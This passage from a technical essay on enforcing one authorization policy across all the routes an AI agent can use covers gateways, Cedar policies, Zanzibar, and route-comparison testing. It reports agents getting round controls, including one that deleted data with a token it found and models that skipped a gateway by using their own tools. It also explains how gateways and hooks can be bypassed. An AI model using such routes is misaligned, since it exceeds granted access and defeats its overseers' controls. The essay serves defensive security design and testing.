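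The operating system can intercept a program's attempts to open files, start other programs and make connections. An agent would find this check very hard to avoid, but it reveals little about what the agent is doing. An encrypted connection to the hosting service looks the same whether the agent is reading code or giving someone else access to it. Network controls have the same problem unless they can decrypt the traffic. A missing rule leaves a connection open, while a broken firewall tends to block useful work as well. The company's IT staff maintain these controls, which cover only the machines and networks they manage.

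With a limited credential, an authorization server makes much of the decision when it issues a token. The token's limits apply wherever the agent uses it, but they cover only what the server could specify in advance. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, which describes Cloudflare's proposed architecture, gives the example of DPoP, a standard that ties a token to a key. DPoP covers the method and address of a web request but not its body, which is where a sharing request might name Dana or a stranger as the recipient. An agent also escapes the limits if it finds another credential, such as a login saved in the browser. If the authorization server goes down, no new task can start, but tokens it has already issued usually keep working until they expire, even if the owner has changed their mind. The team that manages the company's accounts maintains this check.

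The table shows what happens if the company checks policy in only one of these places and the owner has not agreed to give Dana access. The credential in the last column is a token that doesn't permit sharing.

| Route | Resource | Gateway for tools | Harness | Operating system or network | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it unless it can interpret the click | Stops it only by blocking the hosting service | Stops it if the browser's login has the same limits |
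| Command | Stops it | Misses it | Stops it if it recognises the command | Stops it only by blocking the hosting service | Stops it if the command uses this token |
| API | Stops it | Stops it if the request goes through the gateway | Stops it if the agent uses a tool with the hook | Stops it only by blocking the hosting service | Stops it |
| Script | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it once the script is running | Stops it only by blocking the hosting service | Stops it if the script has no other login |
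| MCP tool | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it if the tool runs on another machine | Stops it unless the tool uses its own account |

Only the check at the resource works on all five routes without conditions. Errico treats a check at the tool or API mainly as a fallback for hosted agents whose vendors offer no hook. That seems to understate its role for permission changes, since a check at the database doesn't depend on which route the agent took.

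The other places trade off information about the action against resistance to bypass. Errico rates a check in the operating system's kernel "very high" for resistance and "low" for understanding actions, while a hook in the agent's software gets "medium" and "very high". A gateway gets "high" for both. These ratings are Errico's judgements, not measurements, but they fit the repository example. They also explain why Errico recommends several layers that all use a single policy engine.

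### Gateways on the market and in research

Amazon sells a gateway check as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the check's full release in thirteen regions that March. The gateway refuses every tool call unless a policy permits it, and it omits from the agent's list any tool that the policies would always refuse.

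AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the check is outside the tools as well as the agent because rules spread through the code of many tools are hard to audit. It describes the result as a single checkpoint that the model can't circumvent, but only for tool traffic "routed through the Gateway". The agent at PocketOS sent its deletion straight to Railway's API with a token it had found, so the request would not have passed through a gateway in front of its official tools.

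This kind of bypass also happened in testing. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that runs on a separate machine, where the agent can neither read nor change the policy. Kodathala tested it with two agent products, leaving their own shell, file and web tools enabled. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest. A program can scan the agent's configuration and raise an error if overlapping tools are turned on. The company can put the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway. Or the gateway can keep all the passwords and tokens, so the agent refers to a secret by name and the gateway inserts it after allowing the call. The gateway thus depends on network and credential controls to ensure that agents use it.

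Even a well-placed gateway needs information about who made a request. Kodathala ran nine attack scenarios against the full design, which verifies a signature on each of the user's messages, and against a version that checked only a call's arguments. The full design blocked all nine. The reduced version blocked only four, because in the other five someone other than the owner requested something the owner was allowed to do. Kodathala wrote both versions, so the result compares versions of one design rather than competing products.

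Even a gateway with good information can check only what the agent asks a tool to do. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that saves text to a file. Its description mentions only saving, but its code also sends the tool's name and the size of the text to a metrics service. That might matter to a company with secret code, and a policy that allows saving files would let it happen unnoticed.

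Adam and colleagues propose analysing a tool's code in advance to list all its effects, then running each risky operation inside a small sandbox in the tool. A policy engine on the user's side decides whether to allow the call and sends the sandbox its limits, such as which folder the tool may write to, so the decision and the enforcement happen on different machines. The tool's developers have to add the sandboxes, and the user's side needs proof that the server is running the analysed code. The researchers have a prototype and preliminary results from one real tool server.

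Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026, checks each tool call before it runs and supports several policy languages. Microsoft also tested a model with only safety instructions for protection and measured a policy violation rate of 26.67 percent across 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that the toolkit does not connect permitted actions that together do harm, so it could allow both the confidential read and the outside message that discloses the data. The toolkit also enforces policy in Python code rather than in the operating system. According to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an independent guide, the toolkit's documentation therefore recommends running agents in separate containers.

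### One policy and one request

All these designs separate the policy decision point from the enforcement points, so a company can write its rule about repository owners once and use it in the database, the gateway and the harness.

Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, shows what such a rule looks like. *Cedar* (2024) explains that developers can move authorization rules out of an application's code and into separate policies, and have the application ask Cedar's engine for each decision. Two policies are enough for the repository:

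```
permit (
  principal in Group::"Staff",
  action == Action::"GrantRead",
  resource
)
when {
  resource.approvedReaders.contains(context.recipient)
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"GrantRead",
  resource
)
when { resource.archived };
```

The first policy lets staff give somebody read access if the owner has approved that person. The second prevents anyone from sharing an archived repository. Now suppose the agent asks, by any of the five routes, to share the billing repository with Dana. The enforcement point sends the engine this request:

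| Part of the request | Value |
|---|---|
| Principal | The employee |
| Action | `GrantRead` |
| Resource | Repository 4127 |
| Context | `recipient` is Dana |

The engine also receives the company's record for repository 4127, which isn't archived and has no approved readers. The first policy doesn't match because Dana isn't on the list, and the second doesn't match because the repository is active. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the rule for combining the results. If P is the set of matching "permit" policies and F the set of matching "forbid" policies, then

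decision = allow if P ≠ ∅ and F = ∅, and deny otherwise.

Here both sets are empty, so the result is "deny". If the owner adds Dana to the approved readers, the same request produces "allow". If somebody then archives the repository, it produces "deny" again, because one matching "forbid" overrides any number of permits.

The request has no field for the interface, so all five routes get the same answer as long as their enforcement points fill in the other fields correctly.

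Missing data can cause Cedar to refuse a request or to allow one it should refuse. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error. Suppose the record for repository 4127 has no `approvedReaders` field. Cedar ignores the first policy, and the request fails because nothing permits it. But if the `archived` field is missing, Cedar ignores the second policy, and an archived repository can be shared. Cedar can check policies against a description of the expected data, which catches many such mistakes. It is still safer to put an essential requirement in the "permit" policy, where an error leads to a refusal.

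The policy must also match what its author meant, because consistent authorization applies any mistake in it everywhere. In an example from AWS's documentation, refunds may be "$500 or less", but the policy permits only amounts under $500. The mistake is harmless in documentation, but in a deployed system a customer owed exactly $500 would be wrongly denied a refund at every enforcement point.

### How many enforcement points can share a policy

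A system can in principle have any number of enforcement points, but it is hard to keep them all using the same rules and the same facts. Cloudflare's design shows how much work this takes even with two.

Silverlock enforces policy in both the harness and the network. The harness check can distinguish a read from an update, while the network check covers traffic from any program the agent starts. Each can catch some of the other's mistakes. Both use the same policy for the task and the same record of what the agent has already read.

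When an agent asks for protected data, the harness holds the response and releases it only if every enforcement point confirms that it has adopted the new restrictions, such as a ban on contacting outside addresses. Restrictions can only tighten during a task, and Silverlock calls the mechanism a "trust ratchet". It would stop an agent from reading confidential code in one interface and sending it out through another, but it would also block some harmless messages. The article describes a reference architecture and does not measure how well it works.

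At Google, far more enforcement points share a decision service. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) describe Zanzibar, the system that stores and checks permissions for hundreds of Google's services, including Calendar, Drive, Photos and YouTube. When somebody opens a document, Drive queries Zanzibar to check whether that person may view it, then shows or withholds the document.

Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar held more than two trillion permission records and answered over 10 million requests per second from more than 10,000 servers. During one week in December 2018, the median time for an ordinary check peaked at about 3 milliseconds, the 95th percentile at about 11, the 99th at 20 and the 99.9th at 93. They measured these times at the servers on live traffic, so the figures exclude the trip from the calling service. The slowest checks matter because a page of search results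 often needs tens or hundreds of checks.

Zanzibar also had to avoid applying old permissions to new content. Suppose the billing repository's owner removes Dana and then adds customers' passwords to the code. A data centre that hasn't received the removal could let Dana read the passwords. To prevent this, a service stores a time marker with each new version of its content and sends the marker with later checks. Zanzibar must then use permissions at least as recent as the marker. Most checks can still use a nearby copy of the permissions, because most content hasn't changed recently.

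Zanzibar's availability stayed above 99.999 percent for three years, which amounts to less than two minutes of worldwide downtime per quarter. Pang and colleagues measured this by replaying a sample of real requests and counting those that succeeded within 5 seconds, or 15 seconds for requests that needed very recent data. They excluded malformed requests and those from services over their quotas.

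This is strong evidence that hundreds of applications can depend on one decision service, but weaker evidence that an ordinary company could run one as well, since few can copy their permissions to more than 30 locations. Zanzibar also leaves enforcement to each service. If a developer at Drive forgot to add a Zanzibar check before showing a document, Zanzibar could not prevent the disclosure. Google's services also had over 1,500 separate configurations, typically about 500 lines long, and two of them could have different rules for similar actions even though they used the same decision service.

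### A common interface for asking

A company that buys its gateway, harness and database from different suppliers needs all three to query the same decision point. AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation project, defines a standard way to do this. An enforcement point describes who is asking, what they want to do, on which resource and in what context, and the decision point replies. Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN* notes that the standard doesn't prescribe how the decision point reaches its answer, so the decision point could use Cedar or something else.

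OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) reports that members approved the core interface as a final specification in January by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions. But a standard request format doesn't ensure that two interfaces describe the same action in the same way. For example, a command and an API request to share a repository could still reach the decision point with different action names.

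The parts of AuthZEN that address this are still drafts. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* lists a framework called COAZ for translating requests from any interface into the standard form, much as Zhu and Wang do with canonical effects. The only interface-specific translation it lists is for MCP. Someone would still have to write translations for the sharing command and for clicks in the dialog.

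Another draft would let a decision point attach obligations to its answer, and an enforcement point would have to carry out all of them to honour the decision. For example, a policy could require each route to notify the repository's owner, which would help with safeguards that now exist only on one screen. A third draft covers refused requests that somebody could still approve. The refusal stays in force in the meantime, and the decision point evaluates the request again after the approval.

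### What a check costs

Published measurements suggest that a check adds little time, but the tests included different things.

| System | Time per check | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | 0.006 to 0.030 ms | Decision on the gateway's own machine, without a trip across a network |
| AEGIS | 8.3 ms (median) | 1,000 tool calls on a local installation, including the request to its gateway |
| Open Agent Passport | 53 ms (median) | 1,000 decisions, using a registry in the cloud |
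| Zanzibar | About 3 ms (peak median) | One week of live traffic, measured at the server |

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a system that intercepts tool calls in the software developers use to connect to a model, so it misses calls made outside that software. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, which uses a hook in the harness. Microsoft reports that its toolkit takes less than a millisecond per call, based on internal tests that measured only policy evaluation.

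The model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so a user would not notice even a 53-millisecond policy check. But a script that the agent writes can perform thousands of actions without waiting for the model. If it reads 10,000 records one at a time, checks of 53 milliseconds add almost nine minutes, while checks of 3 milliseconds add 30 seconds. A company that checks each effect at the resource therefore needs a fast decision point nearby.

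Refusing legitimate work is often a bigger problem than delay. AEGIS wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless tool calls, all 6 of them ordinary database queries that resembled an attack. When Kodathala tested aiAuthZ on banking tasks, the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack fell from 100 to 80 percent. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients, and one task required paying a new one. The two models had resisted the attacks on these tasks without the gateway, so adding it made them less useful without reducing the number of successful attacks. It did block seven tool calls that would have benefited the attacker.

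### A check that requests could skip

The argument's fifth premise is that nothing can skip or tamper with the check. A flaw in Next.js, a framework for building websites, broke this premise. Some developers put their authorization check in Next.js middleware, which is code that runs before a request reaches a page.

In March 2025 the framework's developers disclosed that a request could reach a page without the middleware running. According to Next.js' *CVE-2025-29927* (2025), the cause was an internal marker that the framework used to stop requests from triggering one another in an endless loop. Outsiders could use the marker to skip the middleware. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29927* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10.

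The framework skipped the middleware's policy check because it treated part of the request as evidence that the check was unnecessary. The policy's decisions were not at fault. An authorization system should accept a claim like "the gateway has already checked this" only if the sender can't forge it.

The flaw affected sites that ran Next.js on their own servers and didn't repeat the check later in the application. Sites hosted by Vercel or Netlify were not affected. A developer who moved a site from Vercel to their own server could have lost that protection without changing the site's code.

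The disclosure also shows why a second check is useful while suppliers repair the first. The developers received the report on 27 February, began to examine it on 14 March and released fixes for the two newest versions on 17 and 18 March. They published the advisory on 21 March, before releasing fixes for two older versions on 22 and 23 March. For a day or two, the flaw was public and users of those versions had to block the misleading requests themselves. Sites that also checked authorization in the application were at much less risk.

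Agent hooks depend on a similar assumption. Uchibeke's design assumes that the harness runs the hook before each tool call, and it does not claim to protect against a compromised harness. In a public contest with a $5,000 reward, none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive policy. This shows that attackers couldn't get the check to return a different answer, but it doesn't rule out that they could have bypassed the check if they had controlled the software that calls it.

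A second check only helps if the same fault doesn't defeat both. If two checks each fail to run on 1 percent of hostile requests, and their failures are independent, a hostile request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both. If both checks accept the same forged marker, the chance is still 1 in 100. Silverlock therefore recommends that the harness and the network fail independently where possible, even though they share a policy.

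### When everything depends on the check

Saltzer and Schroeder's objection to shared mechanisms applies here because a shared check is a single point of failure. Pang and colleagues list high availability as a goal because Google's services would have to deny access to users whose permissions they couldn't confirm.

The cost depends on how reliable the check is compared with the service it protects. If the hosting service works 99.9 percent of the time and the check works 99.999 percent of the time, and they fail independently, an employee can share a repository

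0.999 × 0.99999 ≈ 99.899 percent

of the time. Over 30 days the check adds less than half a minute to about 43 minutes of downtime. If the check is only as reliable as the hosting service, it roughly doubles the downtime to 86 minutes. The objection is therefore weak against a service like Zanzibar and quite strong against one gateway on one server.

As its defenders point out, a shared policy can have several enforcement points, so a broken gateway needn't stop requests that the database checks for itself. But this doesn't help if all the enforcement points rely on the same decision service and that service is down. Silverlock acknowledges that the harness and network in his design share a dependency, and he requires that requests be refused when it fails.

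The company can also give each enforcement point its own copy of the policy. The copies keep working during an outage, but they may be out of date. An enforcement point could refuse to add a reader to a repository if its copy hasn't been updated in the last few minutes, while an hour-old copy is probably fine for reading a public manual. The company should set this age limit separately for each effect, because setting one limit for a whole interface would make the decision depend on the route again.

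A wrong rule in a shared policy affects every interface, and it is a harder problem than an outage. Automated analysis can catch some mistakes before a policy takes effect. In an example from AWS, a discount policy excludes limited-edition products, and someone changes the exclusion to apply only to orders of more than 200 units. The new policy allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one would have refused, even though the added condition looks stricter. Cedar's analysis tool reports that the new policy is more permissive, but it can't determine whether the author intended that.

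Engineers usually introduce changes gradually to limit the damage from a bad one. Introducing a new authorization rule on one interface first would create the inconsistency that the shared policy was meant to remove. The company can avoid this by trying the rule on a few repositories first and applying it to every interface that can reach them.

A shared decision point is also an attractive target for attackers. Errico acknowledges that compromising the control system undermines all its guarantees, and Kodathala acknowledges the same for aiAuthZ. A small rule in the permission database that works without the shared service, such as never giving outsiders access to payroll code, would limit what an attacker could gain. Such an extra restriction doesn't make the routes inconsistent, because they all end at the database.

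### Whether the interface should affect the decision

Another objection is that giving the same answer on every interface can be wrong, because interfaces carry different risks. A person clicking in the sharing dialog has probably read the repository's name, but a chat assistant may be acting on an email from a stranger, and an API token may have been stolen.

The risks usually come from facts such as how the user logged in, whether a person is present, and what the agent has read, rather than from the interface itself. A policy can refer to those facts directly. In the Cedar example, the company could add `&& context.strongLogin` to the condition for sharing, which would refuse anybody who had not given a second proof of identity. The rule would apply equally in the dialog and in chat. ServiceNow's chatbot accepted very poor evidence of who was writing, and this rule would address that problem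 on any interface.

The definition of consistency needs a small addition to allow for such facts. Let k₁ and k₂ be the facts about two requests that the policy names as relevant. For the same party in the same state, the decisions must be equal if

E(r₁, a₁, s) = E(r₂, a₂, s) and k₁ = k₂.

The company should include the interface's name among the facts only when no better fact is available, because this condition would then permit any difference between interfaces.

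Security engineers have made a similar change in how they treat network location. Companies used to trust requests from inside their own network more than requests from outside. Google's BeyondCorp project instead based access on the user's identity and the condition of the device. Silverlock describes location after that change as "one signal among many, not a verdict", which would also be a good way to treat the interface.

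Rules that name an interface are also weak against an agent that can switch interfaces. Suppose company policy lets employees share low-risk repositories without asking anyone, and a stranger persuades the agent by email to share one with them. The agent first tries through the chat assistant and then through the API.

| Policy | Request in chat | Same request through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the interface and what the agent has read | Allow | Allow |
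| Refuses to share when the request comes from chat | Refuse | Allow |
| Refuses to share after the agent has read text from outside | Refuse | Refuse |

The second policy gives the right answer in chat but doesn't protect the repository. The third works on both routes because the agent has still read the email when it changes interface. This policy requires the enforcement points to share a record of the agent's task, which is more work than checking the interface's name, and it will refuse some harmless requests.

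A policy can reasonably name an interface when the interface itself is faulty. If the company learns that its old API can be made to accept forged tokens, it should block changes through that API without waiting for a subtler rule. The policy doesn't have to name an interface that is only unable to supply a fact the policy needs. For example, an old API that can't report how the user logged in would fail the `strongLogin` condition anyway.

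Unlike the differences that now exist between many interfaces, an explicit condition appears in the policy, where an administrator can read it, ask who wanted it and delete it when the API is repaired. In the example, nobody at the company decided that the sharing command should skip the owner's agreement, so the administrator has no rule to delete and nobody to ask about it.

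## How inconsistent checks are found

Testers can often find a missing check by comparing interfaces that perform the same action, even if they don't know the company's policy. If the sharing dialog requires the owner's agreement before it changes the permission record, and the sharing command changes the same record without that agreement, one of them is probably wrong. An administrator can't find the missing check by reading the policy, because a gap between interfaces seldom appears in any written rule.

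### Why a difference suggests a fault

Let C(r) be the set of checks that a request must pass on route r before it reaches a particular operation. If routes r₁ and r₂ both reach that operation, somebody should investigate them when

C(r₁) ≠ C(r₂).

Comparing checks is useful because large systems rarely have a complete statement of who may do what. The slides for *AceDroid* (2018), a tool for analysing Android phones, call this the lack of an "oracle", a source of correct answers. The tool therefore compares the checks on several instances of the same resource and treats inconsistencies as potential vulnerabilities.

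An inconsistency between two routes is only a potential vulnerability, because the difference may be deliberate or the routes may do slightly different things. Comparing routes also can't reveal a check that is missing from all of them. For example, if none of the five routes to the repository required the owner's agreement, the comparison would show no difference.

### Missing hooks in Linux

Linux Security Modules, a framework in development in 2001, lets administrators choose a security policy for the kernel, the core of the operating system. It adds hooks to the kernel, points where the code consults the chosen policy before continuing. In *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards (2002) counted 216 hooks in kernel version 2.4.16.

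Programs send requests to the kernel through one interface, where checks would have been easy to verify. The developers instead put the checks deeper in the kernel, next to the sensitive operations, so that a program couldn't swap in a different object after the check. This spread the checks across a very large body of code, so it was not obvious whether every operation had one.

In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) looked for missing hooks by modifying the kernel to record sensitive operations and the authorizations that preceded them. They ran benchmarks, security tests and everyday programs, then searched the records for operations that had an authorization in some cases but not in others. They assumed the developers had placed most hooks correctly, so an exception was probably a mistake.

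One exception concerned a request that changes which groups a process belongs to. Linux still had an older version of this request for old programs. Most such versions converted their values to the new format and passed them to the new code, which contained the authorization hook. This one handled a list that was awkward to convert, so it made the change itself and skipped the hook. As with Optus's unused API, almost nobody had a reason to try the old request. The standard programming library no longer offered it, so the researchers had to write a low-level program to show that it still worked.

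The Linux developers discussed another difference and decided to leave it in place. The kernel checked permission on every ordinary file read. But when a program mapped a file into its memory, the kernel didn't repeat the check on later reads from that memory, so the program could continue reading after losing its permission. The developers left the code alone on the understanding that nobody should map a file that needs a check on every read. Overall, Jaeger and colleagues report five significant anomalies, four of which were bugs that the developers fixed.

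The assumption that most checks are right suited Linux, where developers had tried to check every sensitive operation. In the original repository example, it would lead a tester to report the sharing dialog as faulty, because the other four routes all skip the owner's agreement. Comparing routes shows where they differ, but someone who knows what the company wants has to decide which one to change.

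Records of a running system also cover only the code that ran, and one of the benchmarks ran about 20 percent of the kernel's code. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) therefore analysed the source code without running it. Its tools labelled each sensitive object "unchecked" until it passed a hook and "checked" afterwards, and warned wherever an unchecked object could reach a sensitive operation.

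This produced 524 warnings in four parts of the kernel, most of them false alarms. Many came from functions that only initialised an object or counted how many programs were using it. Excluding these "safe" functions left 126 warnings, still a lot to examine by hand for very few real faults.

The researchers demonstrated one serious flaw in file locking. The kernel checked a file and then looked it up again before locking it, so a program could switch to another file between the check and the second lookup. Ordinary programs have no reason to do this, so recordings of them would probably never have revealed the flaw. Code analysis found it because the object that passed the check was not the object the kernel later locked.

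### Two ways to change a Wi-Fi setting

Android apps use the phone's functions through system services, such as those for Wi-Fi and text messages, and need particular permissions for many of them. *Kratos* (Shao, Ott and colleagues, 2016) examined versions of Android with between about 1,000 and 2,500 entry points in these services. Google's engineers were sometimes unsure what to protect. One had written the comment "Do we need a permissions check here?" above a function that reveals whether the phone has a password.

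The program Kratos compares these entry points. It first maps which functions can call which others, then marks the checks along each path. When two entry points lead to the same underlying function through different checks, it reports a possible inconsistency. It ignores shared functions that are obviously harmless, such as those that convert a value to text.

In Android 4.4, an app could change a Wi-Fi network's settings in two ways. It could send the new settings directly to the Wi-Fi service, or it could ask the service for a messenger, a channel to the internal component that manages Wi-Fi, and send the settings through that. Both ways led to the same function for saving the settings.

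| Permission | Direct request | Request for the messenger |
|---|---|---|
| Read the state of Wi-Fi | Required | Required |
| Change the state of Wi-Fi | Required | Required |
| Control internal connectivity | Required | Not required |

The difference between the two sets of checks is

C(direct) \ C(messenger) = {control internal connectivity}.

Android reserves that third permission for system software, so an app from an outside developer could not make the change by requesting it directly. With the two ordinary permissions, however, the app could make the same change through the messenger. Shao and colleagues found that it could set up a proxy this way and intercept the phone's web traffic. When they reported the flaw, Google had already fixed it in later versions.

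Requests for the messenger were easy to overlook because they changed nothing themselves. A developer deciding whether to protect them might reasonably have considered only what they returned. The check needed to cover what an app could do with the messenger afterwards, or be in the function that saved the settings.

Shao and colleagues ran Kratos on six versions of Android and examined all its reports by hand.

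| Version | Reports | Real inconsistencies | False alarms | Exploitable by an outside app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android 4.4 | 21 | 16 | 5 | 8 |
| Android 5.0 | 61 | 50 | 11 | 11 |
| Android 5.1 | 63 | 49 | 14 | 10 |
| Android M preview | 73 | 58 | 15 | 8 |
| AT&T HTC One | 29 | 20 | 9 | 8 |
| T-Mobile Samsung Galaxy Note 3 | 128 | 102 | 26 | 10 |

About four in five reports were real inconsistencies, a much higher rate than in the Linux source analysis. But an outside developer's app could exploit fewer than one in five of those. Many flaws appeared in several versions, so the last column represents only 14 distinct vulnerabilities. Google's security team had responded about 11 of them, confirming them all but rating them low severity.

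False alarms often came from operations that looked more alike than they were. For example, one function deleted a single record, and another deleted all of them by calling the same code repeatedly. The more powerful function sensibly had an extra check. Some real inconsistencies were harmless. An entry point might lack a permission check but require an object that an app could get only with that permission.

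Eleven of the 14 vulnerabilities involved hidden interfaces, which apps can call even though Android's developer documentation omits them. A company that tests only its documented interfaces could miss most of its vulnerabilities.

Shao and colleagues also noticed three ways to get the hardware address of a phone's network card. A service required one permission, a command-line tool required another, and a file containing the address required none. Kratos compared only services written in Java, so it couldn't detect this inconsistency, which is very close to the problem with agents. In *Semi-Automated Evaluation of Access Control Enforcement in the Android Platform*, Gorski (2020) later compared the checks in services with the permissions on files and found 12 entry points in Android 9 that improperly gave apps access to protected files.

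Researchers have applied the same idea to web applications, where one page may check a user's role before changing a record while another changes it without checking. They found serious flaws that the developers didn't know about.

### Testing an agent's routes

A company usually can't analyse the code of every service its agents use, since much of that code belongs to suppliers. The company can still compare routes in four steps, by sending requests and observing the results.

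1. List the sinks, such as the permission database.
2. For each sink, find every program that can change or read it, then find what can call those programs, and continue until reaching something an agent can use.
3. Send equivalent requests by each route as each kind of user, with test accounts and test data.
4. Compare the decisions, and check at the sink what actually changed.

The second step should include entries that don't look like commands. OpenClaw let users restrict who could send its agent direct messages on the chat service Discord. But in versions up to late February 2026, it didn't consistently apply that restriction to reactions, the small symbols people attach to a message. According to an advisory listed in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, someone not on the permitted list could add an event to the agent's session by reacting to one of its messages.

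In the third step, testers should send requests both through the agent and directly to the service. If they test only through the agent, its language model might decline a forbidden request before it reaches the service, and they wouldn't learn whether the service would have refused it. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a guide for security testers, points out that an MCP server is a web API that accepts requests from any client, so testers can call its tools without an agent.

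The fourth step matters because a service's reply can be wrong. The service might report an error after adding the reader, or report success without adding anyone. HarnessSecurity-Bench likewise measured what had changed instead of relying on what the agent wrote.

### Five routes and three users

Suppose the company has tried to repair the four open routes to its repositories. To check whether the repairs work, it creates a test repository and three accounts. The owner may share the repository. An employee may share it only with the owner's agreement. An intern may read it but may not share it, even if the owner agrees.

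In the first run, the owner hasn't agreed to anything. Each account asks through each route to add the same test user as a reader, and the testers restore the permission record after every request.

| Route | Owner | Employee | Intern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Screen | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Command | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| API | Allow | Allow (fault) | Refuse |
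| Script | Allow | Allow (fault) | Allow (fault) |
| MCP tool | Refuse (fault) | Refuse | Refuse |

The API seems to check whether the user is allowed to share repositories, but not whether this repository's owner has agreed. The script lets everyone share, perhaps because it runs under an administrator's account and the database never receives the requester's identity.

The MCP tool wrongly refuses the owner. This doesn't expose the code, but it blocks legitimate work and gives an agent a reason to try another route. It also makes the tool's two correct refusals in the grid weaker evidence that it checks the owner's agreement. If the tool runs under an account that can't share anything, it would refuse every request whether or not it made that check.

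Each of the four faulty results differs from another result in its column, so a tester could find them without the row of correct results. That row still helps the tester decide which result is wrong, especially in the employee's column, where two routes allow the request and three refuse it. It would also be the only way to find a fault that all five routes shared.

The first run doesn't show why the command refused the intern, even though the command appears to work perfectly. In a second run, the owner agrees to add the test user. The command should now allow the owner and the employee and refuse the intern. If it allows all three, it must be checking the owner's agreement but not whether the person asking may share repositories. In that case, it refused the intern in the first run only because the owner hadn't agreed.

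The two runs require 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 requests. With R routes, U kinds of user and n conditions that can each be true or false, a complete test requires

R × U × 2ⁿ

requests. Six conditions would bring the total for the repository to 960, which software can send without much trouble. It is harder to know which conditions belong in the test. The company might include the owner's agreement and whether the repository is archived, but not think of what happens when two repositories have the same name.

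Gitea, a program for hosting code repositories, had a fault much like the one in the API row. An advisory in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a tester using an access token meant only for public material to request information about an owner with limited visibility. Gitea refused the token on a route for user accounts but accepted it on a route for repositories and returned the content. The version tested already included a fix meant to unify the rule. A tester who checked only the accounts route would have concluded that the fix worked.

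### Scans of public MCP servers

Researchers have begun to scan the internet for MCP servers that lack authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified about 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55 percent (roughly 3,200) exposed their tools without authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

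These results are worrying, but they measure only authentication, so the share of servers with missing authorization checks could be higher or lower than 40.55 percent. A server without a login may offer only public information, and a server that requires one may let every user call every tool, as the script in the grid does.

An outside scan can't easily measure that share. To fill in a grid like the one for the repository, the researchers would need several accounts on each server, knowledge of what each account should be allowed to do, and permission to call tools that change things. They avoided destructive operations and didn't call sensitive tools at scale. They also couldn't reach servers inside companies, where many of the most sensitive tools probably are. Only the people who run a server, or testers they authorize, are well placed to test it properly.

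*Exposed by Design* (2026) covered fewer servers but examined them more actively. In July 2026, its researchers confirmed about 640 active servers over four scans and audited 414 of them. They distinguished servers that would run a tool without any credential from those that merely lacked OAuth, which may use another form of authentication. They consider their total a conservative lower bound because a search engine for internet-connected systems had estimated more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints that May.

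### Repeating the tests

*Exposed by Design* confirmed 464 servers in one scan, but 193 of them (41.6 percent) were absent from the next scan three days later. Some may have been temporarily unreachable, and a company's own servers are probably more stable. Still, a list of MCP servers can become outdated within days, so testing the routes on last month's list may be a poor check of the routes an agent has now.

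Software engineers handle similar changes with regression tests, which they repeat to make sure that new work hasn't broken something. Jaeger and colleagues proposed this for the Linux hooks. Kernel developers would rerun the analysis whenever they built a new version and compare its warnings with those that security experts had already examined. They would then have to consider only the new warnings, not hundreds of old false alarms. The source analysis added about ten minutes to the build.

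The list of accepted warnings needs maintenance too. A reviewer who judged a function "safe" because it only counted users would have to check it again if a developer added to what it does. Jaeger and colleagues' tools flagged such changes for manual review.

A company can do the same with its grid. It should save the results and its reason for accepting any difference, then repeat the tests whenever somebody adds a tool, changes an endpoint or edits a permission setting. It should also repeat them after updating the agent's harness, because an update may change which prompts and settings take effect. It is best to test every route each time, even if the change concerns only one, because several routes may share code or an account. Suppliers can change their services without notice, so the company should also run the tests on a schedule.

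Tests for old faults belong in the grid permanently. Docker fixed a flaw that hid request bodies from authorization plugins, but later left the fix out of a new version. A saved test for the flaw would have caught the omission in the first version affected.

### Matching changes to decisions

The grid tests only the routes on the list, while records at the sink can reveal others. Let W be the set of changes that the permission database recorded during a week, and A the set of changes that the policy decision point allowed. The changes that nobody authorized are

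W \ A.

If the database recorded 240 changes and 237 match an authorization decision, somebody should investigate the other three. They may all have come from the forgotten script. The company doesn't need to know about the script beforehand, because the comparison starts from the recorded changes rather than the interfaces used to make them.

Each authorization decision needs an identifier that the database stores with the change. Matching decisions to changes by time or repository alone could pair an unauthorized change with an approval for something else. The agent must not be able to edit the records of decisions or the records of changes.

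This method finds a bypass only after it has happened, and it can't find a wrong decision. If the API allows the employee to share the repository without the owner's agreement, the change matches an "allow" decision and appears normal. The grid is better at finding that kind of fault. Matching also depends on what the sink records. The old Azure AD Graph API kept no log of reads, so nobody could have compared disclosures through it with the decisions meant to authorize them.

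### Limits of tests and proofs

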